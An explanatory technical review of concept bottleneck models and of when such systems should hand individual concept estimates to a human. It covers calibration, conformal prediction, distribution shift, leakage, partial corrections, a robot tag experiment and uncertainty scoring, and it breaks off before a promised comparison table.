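# Using calibrated uncertainty about intermediate concepts to decide when an AI system should hand over to a human

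## What it means to defer on a concept

Some AI systems reach a decision in two stages. They first estimate properties that a person could name and check, such as whether an X-ray shows a bone spur, and then compute the decision from those estimates. The literature calls these properties concepts. To defer on a concept is to ask a person for its value and have the system do the rest. (Deferral can also mean handing over the whole decision.) The rule that decides when to ask is the trigger. It should fire when the system's estimate is likely to be wrong, which is hardest to ensure on data unlike the system's training data.

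### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the two-stage design its current name. Its main example is the grading of knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists grade the disease on a four-level scale by looking for signs such as a narrowed space between the bones of the joint, bone spurs and calcification. The paper's model uses ten such signs as concepts. A concept detector estimates the ten signs from the X-ray, and a task predictor computes the grade from those estimates alone. When concept k is either present or absent, the detector outputs a probability, written q_k, that it is present.

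On the knee data, reducing each image to ten numbers before predicting the grade did not make predictions less accurate. The typical error was between 0.42 and 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary neural network that predicts the grade directly from pixels.

The restriction also lets a person correct individual concept values. If a radiologist sees that what the detector scored as a bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that value, and the task predictor recomputes the grade. Most papers call this kind of correction an intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated corrections with an oracle, a program that looks up the recorded true value of a concept. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part in that test, so the figure assumes that the person making the corrections is never wrong.

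There are three common ways to train such a concept bottleneck model, or CBM. In independent training, developers fit the detector and the task predictor separately, using the true concept values as inputs to the task predictor. In sequential training, they fit the detector first, then fit the task predictor on the detector's estimates, including its mistakes. In joint training, they fit both at once, weighing errors on the concepts against errors on the decision.

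The choice of training method matters to anyone who plans to use corrections. An independently trained task predictor has learned from true concept values, which are what a person supplies. In the knee experiment, it did slightly worse than the others without corrections and best once the oracle had replaced all ten concepts. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) uses independent training because a sequentially trained predictor may have learned to rely on a wrong concept estimate to reach the right answer, in which case correcting the estimate makes the prediction worse.

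### Where to put the trigger

The obvious trigger for a handover is uncertainty about the final answer. If the probability of the predicted grade falls below some threshold, a radiologist grades the X-ray from scratch. A trigger on a concept acts one step earlier. If q_k for bone spurs is too close to the middle of its range, for example, the radiologist only has to decide whether the X-ray shows a bone spur.

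That narrower question shows her where to look, which helps a good deal. Inviting people to correct whatever looks wrong is a weak substitute for a trigger that directs them to the doubtful concepts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 people, some of whom could change any of six concepts that a CBM had marked as detected or not detected. The display didn't show which marks were doubtful. When the task was to tell two species of sparrow apart, these people changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. So they had some ability to spot errors, but they left two thirds of them uncorrected, and about a third of the participants never changed anything.

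A question about a concept may also need less expertise than a question about the decision. Most people can see that a bird has black wings, but far fewer can name the species. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives this as the standard case for corrections, which help when the concept is easier to judge than the final answer. Some concepts still need an expert, however. In the knee data, radiologists assessed the ten signs as well as the grade, so a concept request there would still need a radiologist, though for a smaller task.

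The rest of the decision stays automated, which saves labour and can also make the decision more accurate. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes an artificial task in which the right answer depends on two features, one available only to the model and the other only to the person. Neither can reliably get the answer alone. Even an ideal rule for choosing between them in each case falls short, because it always ignores one feature. If the person's feature is one of the model's concepts, the system can ask the person for that concept and use both features to decide.

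The two kinds of trigger can also be combined. In Joren and colleagues' design, uncertainty about the final answer triggers the request, but the expert is asked about concepts. In their example, a model puts the probability of melanoma in a photographed skin lesion at 62%, below the required 90%, so it gives no answer. An expert then confirms that the lesion has a dotted pattern and irregular blood vessels, which allows the model to decide.

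This approach requires training data with labelled concepts. Joren and colleagues note that very few datasets have such labels and that those that do are often incomplete. The concepts must also contain the information needed for the decision. If they don't, developers must choose between a less accurate model and one that gets the missing information another way. The second option introduces leakage, which means that information reaches the decision by some way other than the stated meaning of the concepts.

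### Terms for uncertainty

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, of the X-rays to which the detector gives an 80% chance of a bone spur, 80% do show one. Calibration is a property of averages, so a calibrated detector can still be useless for choosing which X-rays to send to a radiologist. If 30% of knees have spurs, a detector that outputs 30% for every knee is perfectly calibrated but gives no basis for choosing between them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of this weakness.

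Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the system gives the model's answer only if a confidence score clears a threshold. The share of cases the system decides without a human is its automation rate, called coverage in papers on selective prediction. If the model's probabilities are calibrated and it answers only when it is at least 90% confident, it will be right in at least 90% of the cases it answers.

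Unlike selective prediction, learning to defer takes into account whether a person would do any better than the model. For each case, the system learns to choose either the model or a human expert, whichever is more likely to be right. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces this approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) extended it to CBMs, so that the system can hand over a single concept, the final decision, or both.

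A conformal set replaces the single estimate with a set of possible values, built to contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The builder works out how large the sets need to be using a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. From here on, "coverage" means only how often the sets contain the true value. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains that, for sets of final labels, one label indicates a confident prediction, several labels indicate an ambiguous input, and an empty set can mean that the input is unlike anything in the model's training data.

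The guarantee needs no assumption about the quality of the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that a bad model yields large sets. The guarantee does require the calibration examples and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. It also holds only on average over cases, so it does not apply to any particular X-ray.

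Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system had in training or calibration and the data it meets in use. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) lists three medical forms: corrupted images, variants of a disease that were absent from training, and new clinics with other scanners and protocols. Any of these can break exchangeability. Koh and colleagues tested a harsher shift on bird photographs, pairing each species with one kind of background in training and shuffling the pairs for the test. Their independently trained CBM named the wrong species 48% of the time and got about 7% of the concept values wrong, or roughly eight of the 112 for each photograph. When the same design was trained and tested on the ordinary photographs, it named the wrong species 24% of the time and got about 3% of the concept values wrong.

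### Four outcomes of a trigger

A concept estimate is either right or wrong, and the trigger either fires or does not.

| | No request | Request to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate right | Correct and silent | False alarm |
| Estimate wrong | Unflagged error | Flagged error |

The benefit of automation comes from the top left cell. A false alarm wastes some of a person's attention, and after enough of them people will start approving requests without checking. The trigger is meant to flag errors. An unflagged error goes straight into the decision, and no one has any reason to look for it. Bungert and colleagues, who sort the final answers of medical classifiers into the same four categories, call unflagged errors silent failures.

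Calibration does not remove confident errors. Suppose a calibrated detector gives each of 1,000 X-rays a 95% chance of showing a bone spur. About 50 of them will have no spur, and a trigger that fires below 90% will flag none of those 50. On familiar data, the operator at least knows roughly how many such errors to expect, and can accept them or raise the threshold.

Under distribution shift, the quantity is no longer known. A detector can be confidently wrong because its training did not teach it to recognize the new input as unusual. In one test by Bungert and colleagues, malignant skin lesions from a clinic outside the training data were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions the classifier had learned from. They looked like benign lesions, and the classifier labelled some of them benign with high confidence. The study compared nine ways of scoring confidence on four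 kinds of biomedical image, and none reliably prevented such failures.

Lehmann and colleagues found the same thing when they tested 16 pretrained image models on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the models remained overconfident. On clean images, setting aside the least confident tenth of the answers made the rest more accurate. This gain shrank to nothing as the cloud increased, and the most overconfident models became less accurate on the remaining answers. Recalibrating on clean images beforehand did not help. At a medium level of cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the models pretrained on satellite and aerial images was 0.400 without recalibration and 0.403 with it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which included cancer images from a hospital outside the training data, describes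 selective classifiers under growing shift as "over-confidently wrong".

These results concern final answers. They probably apply to concepts too, since a concept detector is also a classifier and often built on the same kind of network, but this is an inference.

### Five conditions for a trigger that works

For a request about a concept to rescue a decision, five things have to be true at once.

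1. The failure lies in a concept. A wrong grade can also come from the task predictor, or from something in the X-ray that none of the ten concepts describes, and then no answer about bone spurs will repair it. Nor does a sound final answer prove that the concepts are sound. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that a CBM can be well calibrated on its answer while its concept estimates are unreliable.

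2. The uncertainty rises when the estimate fails. There is some encouragement here from Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, who added noise to bird photographs and found concept estimates markedly more uncertain than on clean ones. But noise is a shift of an obvious kind, and a general rise does not show that the wrong estimates were the ones that rose. It also matters which uncertainty a score measures. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from an ambiguous input, such as a blurred X-ray, and epistemic uncertainty from what the model has not learned, such as the look of a new scanner's images. A score that captures only the first can stay low on a sharp picture of something unfamiliar.

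3. The person knows better. Koh and colleagues assumed this with their oracle, and Pugnana and colleagues object that real experts make mistakes and may not know their own weak spots. Some concepts are also hard for anyone to settle. In the other task that Bogani and colleagues set, people judged whether emails were fraudulent with the help of concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Here too they changed wrong values more often than right ones, but their verdicts were no more accurate on the emails where they had made a change (82%, against 83% on the others). With the sparrows, whose concepts were plainly visible, the figures were 88% and 79%. An X-ray that is noisy but still readable is the favourable case, because the shift defeats the detector and leaves the radiologist's eye intact.

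4. The correction changes the decision for the better. Many corrections will change nothing, because the grade would be the same with or without the spur. Some make matters worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model that put very little weight on getting the concepts right, replacing its estimates with the true values slightly increased the error. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, link such harm to incomplete concept sets, and they stress the situation any trigger creates on purpose, in which a person corrects a few concepts and leaves the others as they are.

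5. The request arrives in time. An X-ray can wait for an answer until the afternoon. A system that acts step by step, such as a robot or a program playing a game, may have committed itself by the time anyone replies, and a wrong estimate of which opponent is chasing it will already have shaped several moves. CBMs mostly serve to classify single items, so their literature has had little cause to deal with this. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) does deal with it, though for whole decisions and not for concepts: there, abstaining means handing control to an expert partway through a sequence of actions, in an environment that has changed since training.

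## Checking that failures lie in the concepts and that corrections repair them

Before working on uncertainty, builders can check that their system's failures come from errors in its concept estimates and that correcting those estimates fixes the failures. They take data from the new setting, replace the estimates with the true values, and see whether the system's decisions recover.

### Playing tag on real robots

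Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran this check on physical robots. They first trained simulated robots to play a version of tag by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. An attacking team tries to reach a goal and a defending team tries to stop it. A robot can remove an opponent from the game by tagging it when it is close by and in front. The defenders win if they tag every attacker or time runs out. Only the defenders learn, and in each game the attackers follow one of three strategies: sweep up the left side, sweep up the right side, or move at random.

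The study's main model estimates five concepts and chooses the defenders' actions from those estimates alone. The table shows its errors in two-against-two games.

| Concept | Meaning | Error in simulation | Error on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Whether an opponent is close enough to tag | 4% wrong | 4% wrong |
| Strategy | Left, right or random | 7% wrong | 53% wrong |
| Target | Which opponent to pursue | 20% wrong | 92% wrong |
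| Orientation | Angle to each opponent | 0.10 | 3.48 |
| Position | Distance to each opponent | 0.11 | 0.81 |

The figures for Orientation and Position are mean squared errors. Orientation is in radians, so a typical error grew from about 18 to about 107 degrees. Position is on a scale from −1 to 1, and its typical error grew from about 0.3 to 0.9.

The real games used four small wheeled Khepera IV robots on a six-foot square field. The robots received no further training. Motion-capture cameras supplied their positions and orientations in the same format as the simulator, so the shift was mainly in how the robots moved, with differences in speed, acceleration and response to commands. Tagged robots also became obstacles, because they vanish in simulation but have to drive off a real field and can get in the way.

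Zabounidis and colleagues compared the concept-only model with two others. One estimated only Range, Strategy and Target, and had a side channel of 23 numbers that pass from the observations to the decision without standing for any concept. The other had no concepts. An oracle supplied the corrections at every time step. The intervals in the table are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the number of real games won.

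| Model | Concepts corrected | Win rate in simulation | Win rate on real robots | Interval for real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | None | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| Concepts only | All five | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| Concepts only | Orientation and Position | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Concepts only | All but Strategy | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Concepts only | All but Orientation and Position | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
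| Side channel | None | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| Side channel | All three | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| No concepts | (none to correct) | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.57 |

The concept-only model lost most of its skill when it moved from simulation to real robots, and correcting its concepts restored that skill. This is good evidence that the failure lay in the concept detector, because the task predictor still chose good actions on robots it had never controlled, as long as it had the true concept values. The corrected model won more often on the real robots than in simulation, possibly because the game had become easier. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that real attackers are easier to tag because they turn and accelerate more slowly than simulated ones.

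The model without concepts won slightly more often than the uncorrected concept-only model because it had learned to drive in circles and tag constantly, whatever its opponents did, not because it coped better with the shift. This strategy worked about as well in both settings.

Most of the repair came from correcting Orientation and Position, which alone raised the win rate from 0.25 to 0.80. Correcting only the other three concepts did not help, even though Strategy and Target were wrong more than half the time. Strategy seems to matter once the other concepts are right, since leaving it out of a full correction led to seven fewer wins in 20.

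Surprisingly, correcting everything except Strategy did worse than correcting only Orientation and Position, even though it added true values for Range and Target. Zabounidis and colleagues report that these extra corrections made the detector's estimates of Strategy worse. That can happen when a system acts step by step, because a correction changes how the robots move and therefore the detector's next inputs. The researchers also observed more collisions when the oracle corrected only Orientation and Position, and the collisions made opponents easier to tag. The gap amounts to four games, so it may also be due to chance.

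Each real-robot figure comes from only 20 games. The win rates of 0.25 and 0.20 differ by one game, and the intervals for 0.60 and 0.80 overlap heavily. The rise from 0.25 to 0.95 is far too large to be due to chance, and it was the only statistically significant improvement from corrections in the study.

The experiment also used an algorithm as the oracle instead of a person. The oracle never made a mistake and answered at every time step, and no uncertainty signal was used to decide when to call it. The results do not show how confident the detector was when it was wrong. Its error rate on Target was 92%, while random guessing between two opponents would be wrong about half the time. This points to a systematic mistake, which a detector can make with full confidence.

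### Why a side channel can defeat corrections

Correcting the side-channel model took it from two wins in 20 to none. The drop means little, but the lack of improvement has two possible explanations. The side channel may have gone wrong on the real robots, which correcting the concepts could not fix. Alternatively, the three corrected concepts may have been the wrong ones, since this model had no Orientation or Position to correct. The concept-only model did no better when the oracle corrected the same three. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the two models differed both in their concepts and in whether they had a side channel.

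Experiments on images can separate them, because the models in those experiments share the same concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. If that predictor would be right 80% of the time and the model is right 85% of the time, the other five points must come from information the concepts don't contain.

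Even a plain CBM can leak information. Its task predictor receives each q_k as a decimal and may learn to use the difference between 0.91 and 0.93 as a clue to a bird's species. When a person overwrites the 0.93 with a 1, that clue is lost and the decision can get worse.

Other designs are built to leak extra information, to make up for missing concepts. A common one, the concept embedding model (CEM), computes two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent, and blends them according to q_k. A correction selects one of the lists, but both come from the image, so the extra information remains.

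Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that this causes a failure on shifted data, which they call leakage poisoning. It develops in four steps.

1. On familiar data the side channel helps. In one test, they kept only a tenth of the labelled concepts in a dataset of 50 animal species. A plain CBM then named the right species 76% of the time, and a CEM 90% of the time.
2. On shifted data the side channel goes astray. It has learned from familiar images, and on a noisy one it produces numbers unlike any that the task predictor met in training.
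3. A person corrects the concepts. In a plain CBM each correction replaces a doubtful estimate with a fixed value, so the predictor's input looks more familiar with every correction. In a CEM the corrected lists still carry the distorted information.
4. The distortion remains even when every concept is right, and the predictor makes its decision from true concepts mixed with unfamiliar numbers.

The effect is clear on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random speckles. With every concept corrected, the plain CBM classified 89.3% of the photographs correctly, with or without speckles, because its predictor receives only the concept values, which were identical in both cases. The CEM, also with every concept corrected, classified 90.6% of the clean photographs correctly but only 75.3% of the speckled ones, a drop of 15 points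 caused by its side channel.

This supports the first explanation for the tag result but does not prove it. Zabounidis and colleagues had tried to keep concept information out of their side channel by reducing the correlation between the side channel and the concepts. Reducing that correlation does not keep the side channel's own contents reliable on a new robot.

### Closing the side channel when concepts are uncertain

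Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a compromise between a plain CBM and a CEM, called MixCEM. For each concept it learns a fixed list of numbers for "present" and another for "absent", the same for every image. It then adds an adjustment computed from the image, which is the side channel. The size of the adjustment depends on how sure the detector is:

list used = fixed list + (1 − H(q_k)) × adjustment

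H(q_k) is the entropy of the concept estimate, which measures its uncertainty. It is 0 when q_k is 0 or 1 and rises to 1 when q_k is 0.5. At a q_k of 0.5, the adjustment disappears and only the fixed list remains. About 28% of the adjustment is applied at 0.8, and about 71% at 0.95.

To support the gate, the developers also drop adjustments at random during training, so that the task predictor learns to work without them. After training, they recalibrate the concept probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve that maps the detector's raw scores to observed frequencies.

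The gain was largest on the animal dataset with a tenth of its concepts. Speckles cut MixCEM's accuracy there from 89% to 17%. Correcting every concept brought it back to 84%, compared with 98% on clean images after the same corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues put the advantage over a CEM at up to about 48%, which most likely means percentage points, since they generally write differences in accuracy as plain percentages. On clean, uncorrected images, MixCEM was slightly less accurate than the CEM, at 88.7% compared with 90.1%. MixCEM also responded better to corrections under other shifts, including blurred images and a move from plain handwritten digits to digits in colour photographs.

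If a shift makes a concept unreadable for the expert as well, as when an X-ray is too noisy for the radiologist, nobody can correct it, and the side channel may still do harm. Corrections also do not always restore full accuracy when concepts are missing. On the speckled animals, accuracy was still 14 points short after correction.

The gate has a further weakness because its formula closes it only when the concept estimate is uncertain. If the detector is confidently wrong on a shifted image, the gate stays mostly open and the distorted information passes through. MixCEM, like the trigger, therefore depends on uncertainty rising when the estimate fails.

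### Partial corrections

A trigger will rarely lead a human to check every concept, so a model needs to be tested with only some concepts corrected as well as with all of them corrected. Verghese and colleagues studied these partial corrections. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the average error after correction minus the average error before it. Correcting only some concepts can increase a model's average error even when correcting all of them does not.

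They trained models with a side channel on bird photographs, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Some of the models had an extra training objective that rewards good decisions when all the concepts are correct. With this objective, correcting every concept no longer did harm on average. Even so, 91% of the orders included at least one point where the model did worse than with no corrections.

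The likely cause is an unfamiliar combination of inputs. A task predictor learns how concept estimates, including mistaken ones, occur together with side-channel values. When a person corrects one concept and leaves everything else unchanged, the predictor may receive a combination that was absent from its training data. A plain CBM has a milder version of this problem if its concepts depend on one another. For example, if a detector wrongly marks a bird's back and wings as blue, correcting only the back leaves a description that may match no real bird.

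Verghese and colleagues proved that leakage is not always harmless under the two conditions that *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argued were enough, namely that the side channel holds all the information the concepts lack and that information about each concept stays in that concept's own part of the model. Their counterexamples satisfy the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, yet corrections still do arbitrarily large harm. The paper's broader claim, that leakage does not necessarily block corrections, still holds, and MixCEM is an example.

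They also offer a remedy in training, where each step corrects a random set of concepts, then one more, and penalises the model if the extra correction raises its error. The penalty changes only how the rest of the model uses the concept estimates, not the estimates themselves. With this penalty, the share of orders with a harmful point fell from 91% to 51%, and the average size of the worst harm fell by 93%. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%.

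It is less clear how much this matters in practice. On the bird photographs, the harms were small on average even before the remedy, though larger for the less complete concept sets. The concepts were also corrected in random order, whereas a trigger would choose doubtful concepts first. The photographs came from the same source as the training data, so the experiment does not show how partial corrections behave on shifted data. This is worth testing, because some partial corrections in the tag results did little or nothing.

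Corrections seem to work better when there is less leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares jointly trained CBMs with versions whose training penalises surplus information in the concept estimates. When the experimenters corrected one group of bird concepts after another, the ordinary models' accuracy dipped markedly midway, while the penalised models improved with every group.

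### Later work on robots

Later studies have taken concepts into harder robot tasks, but they answer different questions from the tag experiment.

In *ECoMEM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a robot a memory of human-readable records. A record might state that one object is inside another, with the time and the supporting evidence. Separate programs write these records from camera images and the robot's own state. A control network then takes the records and the current images as input. On a real robot, a system with this memory completed 68 of 79 trials, and one without it completed 5 of 58. Only one of the two real-robot tasks needed a new type of record, for recognising a scoop of beans.

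This is encouraging for concept detection outside the laboratory benchmark. But the comparison is between having a memory and having none, so it does not measure the effect of a person correcting a wrong record. The control network also has a very wide side channel because it sees the images directly, and information from the images could outweigh a corrected record.

The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) puts concepts into a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change and what rewards will follow. The model is used with a simulated robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. The concepts mostly state which objects are present, and the model estimated them with 91.9% accuracy on held-out data from its training tasks. It then adapted to new tasks through further training, without human corrections.

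Its results still fit the pattern from tag: concepts help with a shift only if they describe what has changed. Learning named concepts sped up adaptation when the robot had to grasp a different object, or when an object started or stopped blocking its path. It made no difference when the object or the arm started in a different place, and none of the concepts described location.

A concept-only design removes the side channel, but it needs enough concepts to work. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated controllers balancing a pole on a moving cart failed to learn when they had too few concepts or an inaccurate detector. In Zabounidis and colleagues' simulated game of tag, a concept-only model trained without Orientation and Position won 23% of its games, compared with 83% for the model with all five concepts. Adding a side channel raised the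 incomplete model's win rate to 51% on average, but results varied widely between training runs.

### Running the correction test

These results suggest a test that a builder can run before designing any trigger, using cases from the new setting labelled with their true concept values and the right decisions.

1. **Measure the system as it is.** Record how often each concept estimate is wrong and how often the decision is wrong, on familiar and on shifted data. Twenty cases will reveal only a very large effect. If 80% of decisions are right, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92% with 20 cases, and from about 71% to 87% with 100.

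2. **Correct every concept on the shifted data.** If the decisions recover, the failures lie in the concepts and a trigger can help. If they don't, correct every concept on familiar data too. Poor decisions there as well point to missing concepts or a weak task predictor. Good decisions on familiar data and poor ones on shifted data point to the side channel, if there is one. In a concept-only model they suggest that the link between the concepts and the right decision has changed. In each of these cases the builder has to change the model first.

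3. **Correct one group at a time.** A group is a set of concepts that belong together, such as all the possible colours of a wing. Correct each group alone, then correct everything except that group. Both are necessary, because a group may matter only when the others are right, as Strategy appeared to in the tag games.

4. **Correct as few concepts as the trigger will.** If people will answer two questions per case, test corrections of two concepts. Count the decisions that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong, since an average can hide the second kind.

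When a system acts step by step, each correction changes the steps after it, so the builder has to run whole episodes from matching starting positions.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give a useful minimum standard for these steps. After any set of corrections, the system should do at least as well as a simple classifier that sees only the corrected values. If it does worse, it would be better to ignore the input and rely on the person's answers alone. Even MixCEM did worse on CIFAR-10 and at one point on a set of face photographs. Both datasets had unreliable concept labels, so it is worth checking the "true" values before trusting the test.

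The third step usually shows that some concepts matter far more than others. *Prism* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which removing a single concept from a program that plays Go on a small board reduced its ability to win by nearly half. The concepts in that study are clusters found by an algorithm and have no human names. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) overwrote concepts in simulated teams to learn what their coordination depended on. A teammate's orientation mattered most.

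A concept should have a handover trigger if the detector often gets it wrong on shifted data, if correcting it improves the decision, and if a person can supply the right value. In the tag games, Range fails the first condition, since the detector was nearly always right about it. The detector was almost always wrong about Target, but Target was not corrected separately in the experiment, so the benefit of correcting it is unknown.

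Orientation and Position meet the first two conditions better than any other concept, but they fail the third because no person can state the angle and distance to every opponent at each time step. A short program could calculate both from the motion-capture data, which is better than triggering a handover to a human.

Strategy is the best concept to ask a human about. About half of the detector's strategy estimates were wrong, and the full correction worked much better when it included strategy. A person watching the game could see which side the attackers were heading for. The attackers keep to one strategy for the whole game, so a single answer would stay valid until the end.

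## Scoring how uncertain each concept estimate is

The correction test identifies concepts worth asking about, such as Strategy in the tag games. A trigger must also select the cases in which to ask, which requires a score for each concept estimate that is high when the estimate is likely to be wrong. Builders can compute this score from a single detector's output or from the differences between several detectors' outputs.

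### Scores from one detector

The simplest score is the distance of q_k from 0.5, |q_k − 0.5|. A trigger might fire whenever this distance is below 0.3, which happens when q_k is between 0.2 and 0.8. The score takes almost no extra computation because the detector already outputs q_k.

Entropy is also free. In bits, it is

H(q_k) = −q_k log₂ q_k − (1 − q_k) log₂ (1 − q_k)

For a concept that is either present or absent, entropy and the probability's distance from one half rank cases by uncertainty in the same order, so a trigger can use either. Entropy becomes useful when a concept has more than two values. If a detector gives the attackers' strategy a 50% chance of being "left" and a 50% chance of being "right", the entropy is 1 bit. If it instead gives "left" 50%, "right" 25% and "random" 25%, the top probability is still 50%, but the entropy rises to 1.5 bits.

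Both scores are weak because they depend on a single output. If the detector gives 0.98 to a bone spur that isn't there, the distance will be large and the entropy low, as for a correct estimate. An output of 0.5 also doesn't show whether the X-ray is blurred or the detector was trained on too few similar ones.

Some designs train the detector to output a spread as well as an estimate. *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Kim and colleagues (2023), represents each concept as a distribution. According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), this model's concept uncertainty rises when the relevant part of an image is hidden, and higher uncertainty goes with lower concept accuracy. *Concepts Worth Having*, by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), instead fits a Gaussian process to each concept. This statistical model compares a new image with labelled examples and returns a mean and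 a variance. The variance is usually larger when no labelled example is similar. The method needs expert labels for only a small part of the data, but it relies on a pretrained vision-language model to place similar images close together.

### Scores from several detectors

Monte Carlo dropout gets several estimates from one trained network. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. Here the builder leaves it on after training, runs the same input many times and measures the spread of the results. This needs no extra training, but 50 runs take 50 times as much computation as one. The runs also share most of their learned weights, so they tend to repeat the same mistakes.

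An ensemble consists of detectors trained separately from different random starting points. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls ensembles of complete networks the gold standard. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network.

When several detectors estimate the same concept, a builder can split the entropy of their average estimate into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies of the individual estimates, and is meant to capture ambiguity in the input. The epistemic part is the remainder, which comes from disagreement between the detectors.

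Suppose five detectors all output 0.5 for a bone spur on one X-ray, and output 0.02, 0.98, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.5 on another. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them.

| Score | Detectors agree | Detectors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Average q_k | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance from one half | 0 | 0 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
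| Epistemic part | 0 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.43 |
| Interval | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.98 |

The 0.31 comes from four entropies of 0.14 and one of 1, divided by five.

The last row is a probability interval, from the ensemble's lowest estimate to its highest. It needs no more computation than the ensemble itself. If the task predictor is linear, the builder can also use the intervals to check whether the ensemble's disagreement could change the decision. A class gets its lowest possible score from the lower end of each interval where the concept's weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. If the same class scores highest for every combination of values within the intervals, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

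One outlying detector can set the width of an interval, so intervals widen as detectors are added to the ensemble. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) found an average width of 0.08 with three detectors and 0.18 with fifteen. A threshold chosen for one ensemble size will therefore not suit another.

### How far to trust the split

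The split into aleatoric and epistemic parts is less exact than the formula makes it look. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. Five detectors that have learned nothing about a concept might all output 0.5, and the formula would then count all the uncertainty as aleatoric, as if it came from the image.

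*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem that affects confident detectors. With N detectors, the aleatoric and epistemic parts cannot vary independently when the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits, or 0.2 bits for an ensemble of five. If four detectors output 0 and the fifth outputs 0.1, all the uncertainty comes from the fifth, yet the formula labels two thirds of it aleatoric (0.094 of 0.141 bits). A trigger that uses only the epistemic part would register very little uncertainty.

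Larger networks make this worse because they are more often confident. In Christensen and colleagues' tests on small photographs and handwritten digits, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks. The aleatoric part was often better at detecting classes missing from training, even though the epistemic part is meant to detect them. Adding detectors raised the epistemic share and improved detection.

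The two kinds of uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A rule that treats the two kinds differently is of little use if almost every case is high on both or low on both.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance instead of entropy. For each possible value, it adds the average of p(1 − p), the aleatoric part, to the variance of p across models, the epistemic part. In the example with disagreeing detectors, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.07 aleatoric and 0.18 epistemic. Using variance avoids some mathematical faults of the entropy version, such as an epistemic part that isn't highest under complete ignorance. The method still depends on the detectors disagreeing when they are wrong.

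### CREDENCE

CREDENCE, a CBM for text by Mukherjee and colleagues, takes the two kinds of uncertainty from different sources so that they can vary separately. A fixed pretrained language model turns the text into numbers, from which five small detectors each estimate every concept. The detectors are built with different settings to encourage disagreement. The variance of their estimates is the epistemic score, and the lowest and highest estimates form an interval. A separate output, which learns from cases where human annotators disagreed or could not determine the concept's value, provides the aleatoric score.

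The main test used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews labelled for four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Annotators marked 52% of these labels "unknown". The table compares CREDENCE with other CBMs. The correlations are rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order.

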